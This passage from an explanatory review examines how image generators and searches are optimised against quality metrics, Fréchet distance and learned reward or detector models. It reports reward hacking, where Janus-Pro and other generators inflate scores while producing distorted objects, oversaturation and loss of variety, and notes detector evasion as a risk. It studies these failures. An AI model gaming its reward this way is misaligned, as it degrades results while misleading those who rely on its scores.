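| Wrong brightness or colour | GMSD, NLPD | GMSD discards brightness, and NLPD was made for greyscale images |

The blur shows that an injective metric is not enough, because a network removing blur cannot recover the original exactly. LPIPS and DISTS represent texture explicitly, which helped with tasks where detail was missing. In noise removal, the same property sometimes led networks to keep noise as if it were texture.

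These results come from networks from 2020, and Ding and colleagues note that the exact artefacts depend on the network, the starting point and the optimisation method. DISTS is their own metric, but the main finding does not depend on how well DISTS performed, because MAE beat several metrics from other groups.

### Similarity is not realism

A full-reference metric corresponds to d(x, x∗) in the compression loss, not to U(x). MAE, for example, is small for a blurred version of the right lawn and large for a sharp photograph of a different lawn, even though only the sharp photograph looks realistic. DISTS comes closer to measuring realism because its score changes little when one patch of grass replaces another.

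With a full-reference metric, at least one realistic image is guaranteed a perfect score, namely the original. If the metric is injective, no other image can have one. A no-reference metric has neither guarantee. Its designers have to rely on human ratings of a limited set of images, and some strange image could score higher than any photograph.

Ding and colleagues also tried the discriminator from adversarial training as a no-reference metric. Adversarial training can produce convincing pictures, but the discriminator's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.366 with human ratings on LIVE, another standard database. They suggest that averaging its scores over many outputs may still help to compare image-processing methods.

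### Three searches with the same metric

*When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for images with high scores on no-reference metrics. Higher scores on these metrics mean better images, the reverse of U. The paper's main example is LIQE, which predicts human ratings unusually well.

They first adjusted the pixels of a flawed photograph to maximise its LIQE score. The score rose, but the textures and colours became distorted, and the picture looked worse than the original.

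Next they added a fidelity term, which penalises changes to the photograph. The search now minimised

D(x, x₀) − λq(x)

where x₀ is the starting photograph, D is a distance, q is the LIQE score and λ sets how much a higher score is worth. Even with the best λ, the picture did not improve. Its score went up, but the changes were invisible. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Raising λ brought back the visible artefacts.

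Both attempts changed the pixels directly. In the version that worked, the search changed the noise from which a diffusion model generates the picture. If h(z) is the picture that the model makes from noise z, the search minimises

D(h(z), x₀) − λq(h(z))

The computer first runs the sampler backwards to find noise that produces the flawed photograph. An ordinary sampler cannot do this exactly, because each step uses a noise estimate for the noisier image, and the backward step does not have that image yet. Zhang and colleagues used an existing method called EDICT, which keeps two copies of the image and updates each with an estimate from the other, so simple arithmetic can undo every step. The computer turns the photograph into noise, adjusts the noise by gradient descent and generates the picture again, for up to 40 rounds.

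The generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ControlNet, an additional network that guides generation towards the content of the starting photograph. The fidelity term compared the 512 by 512 pictures only after shrinking them to 16 by 16, so it preserved the overall layout and colours but let the detail change.

Raising the LIQE score with this method brought real improvements. In one photograph, it removed the blur from an animal's tail and restored natural-looking fur. The results also depended on the metric. A search with MUSIQ, another leading metric, gave the same tail oversized, unnatural hairs, though MUSIQ did better than LIQE on a picture of stamps.

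### How people ranked the metrics

Zhang and colleagues ran the same search with eight metrics on 500 photographs that had ordinary camera faults. For each of the 28 pairs of metrics, they chose 20 photographs with varied content on which the two metrics' results differed strongly. Each of 25 participants compared all 560 pairs of results. The table compares the participants' ranking of the metrics with how well each metric predicts human ratings on SPAQ, a collection of smartphone photographs that none of the metrics had trained on.

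| Metric | Rank correlation with ratings | Rank as a predictor | Score as an objective | Rank as an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1 | 1.220 | 1 |
| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 3 | 1.088 | 2 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 4 | 0.870 | 3 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 7 | 0.433 | 4 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 6 | 0.294 | 5 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 0.855 | 2 | −0.812 | 6 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | 5 | −0.886 | 7 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | 8 | −2.218 | 8 |

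A difference of one point in the fourth column means people would prefer the higher-scoring metric's picture 75% of the time. LIQE's lead over MUSIQ corresponds to only about 54% and is not statistically significant. Its lead over NIQE corresponds to about 99%. These percentages apply to photographs chosen for their contrasting results, so the differences on an average photograph are probably smaller.

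The two rankings agree on the best and worst metrics, but their rank correlation is only 0.62. CLIPIQA+ fell from second to sixth without causing dramatic artefacts. Its pictures often hardly changed, which is harmless for a good photograph but doesn't improve a bad one. A metric can therefore be a poor objective because it gives the search too little guidance, as well as because it steers the search towards worse images.

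Zhang and colleagues used the results to build a new metric, MS-LIQE, which extends LIQE by examining an image at several sizes, as MUSIQ does. Participants preferred its pictures 76.4% of the time against LIQE's, 78.6% against MUSIQ's and 82.5% against UNIQUE's.

These comparisons set one metric's result against another's, so they don't show that either picture was better than the photograph before the search. Better evidence comes from an experiment that used MS-LIQE to improve the output of existing enhancement programs. For each of four sets of pictures, participants compared the best program's results with and without the extra search. They preferred the results with the search in 85.6% and 79.6% of trials on two sets of enlarged photographs, 88.0% on restored faces and 76.8% on brightened night-time pictures. The preference is strong in all four cases, though each figure is based on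 only ten selected pictures.

The experiment gives less direct evidence about realism because participants judged quality, and they may have preferred a sharper face even if a camera would not have produced it.

### What the generator adds

All three searches used the same LIQE function, with the same blind spots, but they differed in which images they could easily reach. A search over pixels can change each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 colour picture separately. Stable Diffusion generates a compressed image of only 16,384 numbers, which its decoder turns into pixels. Both the generator and the decoder learned from real pictures, so a small change in the noise is more likely to rearrange the fur than to scatter errors across the pixels.

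The generator therefore seems to supply the robustness that the score lacks. The combination is useful for improving photographs, but it does not make LIQE a reliable realism score. LIQE would still score the picture with invisible changes from the second search too highly, and an engineer who needs to optimise images outside the generator would still face this problem.

The search also needed ControlNet and a fidelity term in addition to the generator. Without ControlNet, it produced over-smoothed, cartoon-like pictures with invented content, and without the fidelity term, the colours drifted from those of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their ranking as specific to this generator, distance and search method. Reinforcement learning on a reward would weaken the generator's protection further, because it changes the generator itself.

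Freezing the generator does not prevent every kind of overoptimisation. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from many random noises and kept the one that a classifier recognised most confidently as the requested object. Trying more noises made the chosen pictures more recognisable but also more alike. Each picture was an ordinary output of the generator, so the loss of variety was visible only across the set. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. They suggest changing the noise only slightly at each step, so that the search adapts more slowly to the classifier's biases.

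Gradient descent on the noise can also damage individual pictures. *MIRA* (2025) reports that maximising a reward in this way often produces images that score highly but look oversaturated, high-contrast or otherwise unnatural. Keeping the noise close to its starting point does not prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture.

Another safeguard is to require that the noise still look like a random sample from a bell curve, the only kind of noise the generator has learned to handle. Direct noise optimisation penalises noise that does not. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) nevertheless found that more optimisation steps added unnatural fine patterns, which raised the reward while the picture deteriorated badly. A statistical test of the noise can miss regularities, just as a typicality test accepts a blank picture. Zhang and colleagues used ControlNet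 and a fidelity term and stopped after at most 40 steps, so their success does not show that the generator would withstand a longer or less restricted search.

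## Experiments that train a generator to lower its Fréchet distance

The scores in the previous experiments rated one image at a time, so an optimiser could succeed by finding a single image that the score overrated. The Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, rates thousands of images together, so a generator can only lower it by changing its output as a whole. Researchers tried training generators directly on this distance as early as 2020, but they did not make it work at a large scale until 2026, when the images mostly improved.

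### What the distance compares

The distance compares the mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r of the real images' features with the mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g of the generated images' features:

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

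(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. If the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a generator outputs only −1 and +1, equally often. The two distributions look nothing alike, but the Fréchet distance between them is zero because they have the same mean and standard deviation. A divergence in the strict sense is zero only for identical distributions. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) explains that the formula gives the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves, one with the mean and covariance of the real data and the other with those of the generated data. It ignores all other differences between the two distributions.

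Inception produces 2,048 features, so FID compares 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances. Matching all of these by accident is far harder than matching one mean and one variance. But a fault that leaves the features unchanged still does not raise FID.

### FID and human judgement

FID conflicted with people's judgments even when developers used it only to compare finished generators. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 people about 41 generators. Participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training data, and said whether it was real. The researchers rated a generator as more realistic the more often people misjudged its images.

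Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet FID often ranked GANs above them. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric that used Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rates. Variety affects FID, and the participants judged only realism, but a lack of variety in the diffusion models' output does not seem to explain the mismatch. One GAN, GigaGAN, had less variety than most of the diffusion models and still got a better FID.

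Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to Inception. When they computed the same distance with DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images, the results agreed much better with human judgments. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), however, argues that DINO and CLIP features share Inception's weakness with fine texture.

### Turning the distance into a loss

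Every part of the Fréchet distance formula has a gradient, so in principle a developer can train a generator to lower it. The obstacle was that a reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, and calculating gradients through all of them at every step would take far too much computing power. A normal training batch has at most about a thousand. The features of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 of the 2,048 possible directions, so even a perfect generator would appear to have no variation in the rest.

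Yang, Geng and colleagues (April 2026) note in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that earlier work estimated the distance from single batches, which was too noisy for large-scale training. Their method, FD-loss, solves this by estimating the distance from many images but computing gradients only from the newest batch. It comes in two versions.

One version keeps a queue of features from the last 50,000 or so generated images. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new images, and their features replace the oldest 1,024 in the queue. The computer uses the whole queue to calculate the Fréchet distance, but treats the older features as fixed numbers.

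The other version stores no individual features. It keeps a running average of the mean and of the second moment M, which is the average product of each pair of features:

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch

The covariance is then M − μμᵀ. With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the average, and older batches gradually fade.

The one-feature example shows what the gradient does to each image. An image with feature value f gets pushed towards

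μ_r + (σ_r/σ_g)(f − μ_g)

With the numbers above, images at 0, 0.5 and 1 have targets of −1, 0 and 1. The first two move down and the third stays put, which spreads the images out and lowers their mean. Once the generated mean and standard deviation match the real ones, every image is at its target and is no longer pushed.

### A better FID than real photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with pMF-B, a small generator that makes a picture in a single step. Before the extra training, its FID was 3.31. Estimating the distance from single batches made the images worse and raised FID to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89, and the running average lowered it to 0.81. With a queue of 500,000, much of which came from outdated versions of the generator, FID rose to 1.22.

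The largest version, pMF-H, reached an FID of 0.72 after longer training. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 rather than zero because FID compares them with the training set, which contains different photographs. The generator could score lower than real photographs because it had trained to reproduce the same means and covariances that FID compares. *FeaTok* (2026), a study of how generators encode images, warns that FID no longer tracks image quality at values this far below 1.68.

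Yang and colleagues therefore propose a broader measure. For each of six networks, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from it. They then average the six ratios, so real validation photographs score 1. Besides Inception and DINOv2, the networks are ConvNeXt-v2, SigLIP2, CLIP and MAE. (MAE here means a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, not mean absolute error.)

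The best average ratio for images of 256 by 256 pixels was 1.89, from a version of pMF-H trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together, which had an FID of 0.77. The version trained on Inception features alone had the record FID of 0.72, but its average ratio was 4.86. A model for images of 512 by 512 pixels reached an average ratio of 1.81.

The ratios behind the 1.89 differ widely. The ratio was 0.35 for MAE, 0.46 for Inception and 0.57 for ConvNeXt-v2. By these three measures, the generated images were closer to the training set than real photographs were. For CLIP, which was not used in training, the ratio was 5.77. A developer who looked only at the first three might conclude that generating realistic ImageNet images was a solved problem.

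### Does the model with the best FID look best?

The table shows the results of training pMF-B on different features. The last column gives the ratio for CLIP, which none of these models trained on.

| Features used in training | FID | Average of six ratios | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
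| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled the distance from real images, as measured by FID. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the models trained on newer features made objects with better structure than the Inception model did. Their sample pictures support this, but they did not have independent judges compare the models' images. Different networks also give conflicting results. ConvNeXt-v2, which was not used to train either model, gives a ratio of 1.26 for the Inception model and 2.69 for the SigLIP2 model.

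The human study, with 17 people and 2,929 votes, included only generators trained on the three-network combination. Participants saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity. They preferred the newly trained generators to the originals in all three generator families. But they chose real photographs more often than pictures from even the most successful generator, pMF-H, whereas FID had ranked the generated pictures above the real ones.

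### Why the images did not collapse

These results are some evidence against the idea that optimising a realism measure ruins the images. Training on Inception features alone made pMF-B's images look better, despite the known weaknesses of those features.

One reason is that the distance applies to a population of images. When Karczewski and colleagues searched for images with the lowest −log p(x), they found blank pictures and cartoons, because a single simple image could score extremely well. The Fréchet distance would heavily penalise a generator that repeated one image, because its output would have no variation. The distance also cannot fall below zero, which a generator would reach if it matched the real distribution exactly. This works only if the distance is estimated from enough images, as the failure with single batches shows.

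Training with this loss also doesn't produce a fixed realism score. The gradient for each image depends on the generator's current mean and covariance, much as Theis's best critic depends on the density of the generated images. An engineer therefore could not use the final gradients to judge a photograph from another source.

The starting point probably helped too. Yang and colleagues always began with a pretrained generator and changed its weights in very small steps. In a stress test, they used steps 100 times larger and trained on Inception-based measures, including the Inception Score, which is higher when Inception classifies each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. The Inception Score rose to 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and FID was 2.09, still better than the original 3.31. But the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the average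 of six ratios rose to 50.66. The test changed both the step size and the target, so it doesn't show which made the pictures worse.

FD-loss can also work on a pretrained network that starts out producing bad images. JiT-L normally needs 50 denoising steps, and its output after one step is useless, with an FID of 291.59. Training with FD-loss turned it into a one-step generator. Using Inception features alone brought FID down to 0.77, but the average ratio was 12.86 and some images had artefacts. Adding SigLIP2 and MAE features gave an FID of 0.85 and an average ratio of 3.29. Richer features seem to matter more when the generator starts out worse.

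Later studies extended the method to other parts of the generating process. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) adapts it to generators that build a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens. In *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained only the decoder, which turns the generator's compressed output into pixels. One pass of training lowered the average of six ratios by 34% to 60% on all 11 models they tried. Much of the measured gap must lie in how the decoder renders a picture, because the generator's own output stayed the same. The average again hides a disagreement among the ratios, since the distance in ConvNeXt-v2 features increased for all three sizes of a generator called VAR.

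### Fréchet hacking and features that adapt

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the blind spots directly. They froze pMF-B and searched for one noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every picture. The resulting pattern was plainly visible and lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In another experiment, they trained the generator JiT-B on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio got 8.5% worse, which they call Fréchet hacking.

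A remedy published in August keeps the three fixed networks and adds a copy of Inception that continues to learn. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance and updating this copy's features, with the generator held fixed, to increase the distance between real and generated images. If the generated images have a fault that the current features miss, the copy can learn to detect it.

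The network could increase the distance without finding any new difference between real and generated images, just by multiplying all its features by a large number. Multiplying them by 10 multiplies the distance by 100. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, which means shifting and rescaling them so that those of real images always have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. If a feature has a standard deviation of 2 for real images and 1 for generated ones, whitening changes these to 1 and 0.5, and the result is the same if the feature is first multiplied by 10. Without whitening, FID rose to 10.69.

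The table compares the method with several alternatives on JiT-B. It separates the networks used in FD-loss from the three that no version used in training. The middle column is calculated from the published averages.

| Training method | FID | Average ratio, training networks | Average ratio, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for longer | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.63 |
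| FD-loss with a frozen extra network | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |

The improvement on networks outside the training set is good evidence that AdvFD did more than exploit its own loss. The result with the frozen network shows that the benefit came from adapting the features, not just from adding more of them. In the second row, longer training made the results worse mainly on the networks whose Fréchet distance the loss was meant to lower, so the problem was failed optimisation rather than hacking.

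The gains were smaller for generators that were already strong. On pMF-H, the average ratio for the other networks fell only from 2.69 to 2.50. Gao and colleagues ran no human study, so the claim that the images look better rests on these ratios and on selected samples. The adaptive network also adapts to one generator, like the critic in a GAN, and they did not test whether it could score images from other sources.

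### When better images increase the distance

The Fréchet distance measures similarity to a reference set, whatever that set contains. Yang and colleagues trained two one-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, using different reference sets. The version trained with photographs as its reference set tended towards photorealism. The other version's reference set was stylised pictures made by GPT-4o, and it took on their look.

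The basic loss also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* points out that FD-loss compares the output as a whole, not separately for each condition. If a generator drew dogs when asked for foxes, and equally often drew foxes when asked for dogs, its overall set of pictures would stay the same, and so would its distance.

Improving individual pictures can make the Fréchet distance worse. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Adding steps reduces the numerical error in each picture, and it raised the average ImageReward, a learned score of human preference, but it also raised FID.

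To find out why, they split the distance into contributions from different directions in feature space. Let T be the map that moves the bell curve fitted to the real features onto the generated one with the least average squared movement. For a direction w of length 1, the contribution is

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

over points x from the real bell curve. By Pythagoras's theorem, the contributions of 2,048 perpendicular directions add up to the full distance.

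At 50 steps, FID was 14.6. A single direction accounted for 24% of it, and the next largest for 3.8%. To interpret the largest direction, Lee and Kim used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 concepts, such as whether they showed a simple subject or a cluttered scene. They then compared Inception's features at the two ends of each concept. The direction corresponded best to simplicity of composition. As the number of steps grew, the pictures shifted further from COCO's busy scenes towards single objects on simple backgrounds.

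That direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID. It corresponds only roughly to "simplicity", which accounted for about two fifths of the rise when measured by itself. The contributions of many smaller directions fell, but not enough to offset the rise. The higher FID correctly reflected that the collection had become less like COCO, but it doesn't show that each picture had become less realistic. ImageReward can't show whether that happened either, because it measures preference.

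The result also depends on the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that the density of a dataset in feature space helps determine whether FID falls as image quality rises. When Lee and Kim repeated their experiment with six reference sets, more steps raised FID for COCO, Flickr and ImageNet, lowered it for two collections of faces, and hardly changed it for a collection of images chosen for their beauty. The average features of the generated pictures moved in a similar direction every time, towards some reference sets and away from others.

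Researchers found a related problem in video, where the Fréchet distance is usually computed with I3D, a network that recognises actions. They blurred real clips in two ways, using either the same blur for every frame or a new one each time, which makes the clip flicker. At medium strength, the flickering clips were only 18% further from the originals than the steadily blurred ones when measured with I3D's features, but more than three times as far when measured with those of another network, VideoMAE-v2.

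## Experiments that train a generator on learned rewards and detectors

A learned reward scores each image individually, whereas the Fréchet distance needs thousands of images. The reward is usually a neural network that predicts which of two images people would prefer, or whether an image is synthetic.

### How reinforcement learning changes a generator

Most recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for language models. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, for example 16 of them, and the reward model scores each one. The computer then converts each score r into an advantage, which measures how far the image is above or below the rest of its group:

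A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four images with scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Training should now make images like the last two more likely. With a diffusion model, the computer adds fresh noise during sampling, so each denoising step has many possible outcomes, and the weights determine how probable each one is. Training raises the probability of the steps that led to the better images and lowers the probability of the others. If ρ is the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, the weights move in the direction that increases

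average of min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − β · D_KL

Here clip(ρ) limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, so that one score that is high by chance cannot change the generator much. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generator in training and the one it started from, and β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

The drift penalty slows learning as well as reward hacking. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, a model of human preferences. A run without the penalty raised the average score from 21.70 to 22.82, but a run with it reached only 21.84. They found that a large penalty weight (β) restricts training and a small one does not prevent hacking.

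Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, point out that scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 give exactly the same advantages as the four scores above. Gaps of 0.001 may be only noise in the reward model, yet the generator learns from them as strongly as from gaps ten times larger. Sun and colleagues therefore raise the difference from the group mean to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, the group with the larger gaps counts a hundred times as much. On a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, the generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 when trained with this change and 0.54 when trained without it.

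The noise that GRPO adds can also distort the reward. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work showing that too much noise leaves grain in the finished images, which a reward model may score as fine texture.

### Distorted objects under every reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with GRPO and found reward hacking with every reward they tried. Some researchers have suggested that GRPO should exploit a reward's weaknesses less than gradient descent does, because it needs only the scores and not their gradients. The team trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS, which predicts human preferences; Grounding DINO, which checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a language model that judges whether the image matches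 the prompt; and the sum of HPS and Grounding DINO.

Each reward had its own side effects. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and scores on other metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced plain scenes centred on one object, and scores for beauty and image quality fell. All four runs produced distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

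To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained visible artefacts. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
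| ORM (match with prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO (objects) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so HPS hardly distinguishes the clean images from the flawed ones. Grounding DINO and ORM usually give the clean and flawed images the same score, although when the scores differ, the clean image gets the higher one about three times out of four. In GRPO, a tie means that the clean image gets no advantage over the flawed one, so training does nothing to remove the fault. Training with MANIQA as the reward would encourage many of these faults.

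ArtifactReward is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

R = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

They used a program and about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining Qwen. The program collected examples that Qwen got wrong with the current wording, had a language model revise the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final wording lists things to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

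### Did the flawed rewards make images less realistic?

The benchmark results do not show that flawed rewards consistently make the images worse. This table gives the realism scores that GPT-4o assigned after training for two versions of Janus-Pro, one with one billion weights and one with seven billion.

| Reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
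|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |

Training on each flawed reward made the small model's images more realistic by this measure, even though HPS had barely beaten guessing on the pairs. This is likely in part because the small model's images were poor to begin with, and making pictures clearer and better composed can raise their overall rating even if some objects are distorted. The large model had less room for such gains, and training it on HPS alone made its images less realistic.

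The measured benefit also depends on the judge. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a different AI model to check how faithful images are to reality, the small model's score fell from 0.7642 to 0.7569 after training on HPS alone. With ArtifactReward added, it rose to 0.9302. ArtifactReward therefore improved the scores from both judges, whereas HPS alone improved only those from GPT-4o. Hong and colleagues had people label the artefacts in the 202 pairs, but used AI judges for these benchmarks.

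Used with HPS on the small model, ArtifactReward lowered GPT-4o's rating for beauty from 0.6115 to 0.5470, mostly because the colours became less vivid. It also misranked 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer or more intensive training might produce faults that it misses.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows the timing of the damage more clearly. The training reward and a separate preference score rose together at first, but the separate score later stalled or fell, as one would expect if training finds ordinary improvements before it finds the reward's blind spots. The generator had begun to add people nobody had requested and to use an anime style when the prompt didn't specify one.

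Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on one score, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, and tracked three others. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and another measure of text matching by 6.2%, while two preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A developer who checked only the two text-matching scores would have missed the decline. CLIP was also the least accurate of the four at predicting human preferences, at 60% compared with 73% to 88% for the others.

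Ba and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training target. Suppose the best picture for one prompt can score 0.7 without exploiting the reward, and the best for another can score 0.9. If training pushes both scores towards 1, it keeps pushing the first past 0.7, where only exploits can raise it. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores among the images sampled for it. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the images improved on all four rewards at once.

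### Detectors as rewards

Preference is also a poor substitute for realism in principle, because a dull snapshot can be realistic. *RealGen* therefore rewards images that detectors classify as photographs. Forensic-Chat detects visible faults such as greasy skin and malformed hands, while OmniAID responds to fine pixel patterns that people may not see. A third reward is for following the prompt, since a generator could otherwise learn to produce realistic images that don't match it.

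Training had two stages. In the first, a language model learned to rewrite prompts so that the frozen image generator, FLUX.1-dev, produced pictures that scored well. It learned to add detail, natural flaws and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". In the second, the image generator trained on the same rewards while the language model stayed frozen. Both stages together took only about 230 steps.

For the evaluation, GPT-5 chose the more realistic of two pictures with similar content. The table gives the share of comparisons with real photographs that each generator won. It also gives two scores from 0 to 100, where higher means more likely to be real. One is from Effort, a detector not used in the training, and the other is from GPT-5 when it looked for common artefacts in a single image.

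| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | Effort | GPT-5, single image | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61% |
| PickScore | 12.75 | 45.15 | 22.96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.12% |
| Detectors | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.41% |
| Detectors, with rewritten prompts | 38.35 | 96.73 | 50.15% |

The 50.15% win rate depends partly on prompt rewriting. Training the generator on detectors accounts for most of the gain, because the win rate without rewriting is already 43.41%.

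The rise on Effort is good evidence that the generator learned more than the quirks of two particular detectors, but weaker evidence that its pictures look more like photographs. Detectors learn from similar collections of synthetic images, so several may respond to the same invisible pattern, and a generator that stops producing it would evade them all. Effort's scores also agree poorly with GPT-5's judgments of which generators are realistic. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored only 5.70 on Effort but won 33.71% of its comparisons with photographs, while FLUX-Pro scored 20.94 and won only 18.20%.

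GPT-5's choices are closer to what a viewer would notice. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5 could not distinguish the pictures from photographs, if it chose only on realism. But it might favour polished pictures over plain ones, and many of the photographs came from free stock-photo websites. The comparison between rewards is more convincing than the 50% figure, because a general bias would affect all the versions of FLUX.1-dev. Bias could explain the gap between 43.41% and 22.96% only if GPT-5 favoured something that detector training adds and PickScore training does not.

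*RealGen* includes a human evaluation, but it reports the results in a supplement and bases its main claims on detectors and GPT-5. Some AI models now spot synthetic portraits better than people do, so using them for a first comparison is reasonable. However, their scores cannot show that people would mistake the images for photographs, especially when the generator was trained to avoid the faults AI models look for.

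Detector rewards are also used outside research prototypes. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used one to train its open image generator, LongCat-Image. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), even a small share of synthetic images in the training data gave the output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The developers used a detector to remove synthetic images before training, then used a detector as a reward during reinforcement learning. There were several other rewards, including ones for beauty and legible text, so the detector's contribution can't be judged from the finished model.

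### A detector that marks the faulty region

Human evaluations more clearly support a narrower kind of detector, one that looks for malformed bodies and objects. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark such faults in about 600,000 generated images. They trained a model called ARGUS on the marked images to draw a box around each fault, then froze it and used it as a reward to train FLUX.1-dev.

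The boxes help because a single score for a whole picture does not show what was wrong with it. If a beautiful picture contains a six-fingered hand, training on an ordinary reward may raise the probability of everything in it, including the hand. Li and colleagues instead lower the reward only around the hand. This requires the hand to be in roughly the same place in every image of the group, so the images share the early denoising steps, which fix the layout. The sampler adds noise only in the later steps, which determine the details.

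ARGUS could have learned the shortcut of flagging every hand as faulty, so its training included many extra images of normal hands and limbs. The generator could have learned to hide hands, so the test prompts required difficult body parts to be visible, and a picture that left them out counted as a failure.

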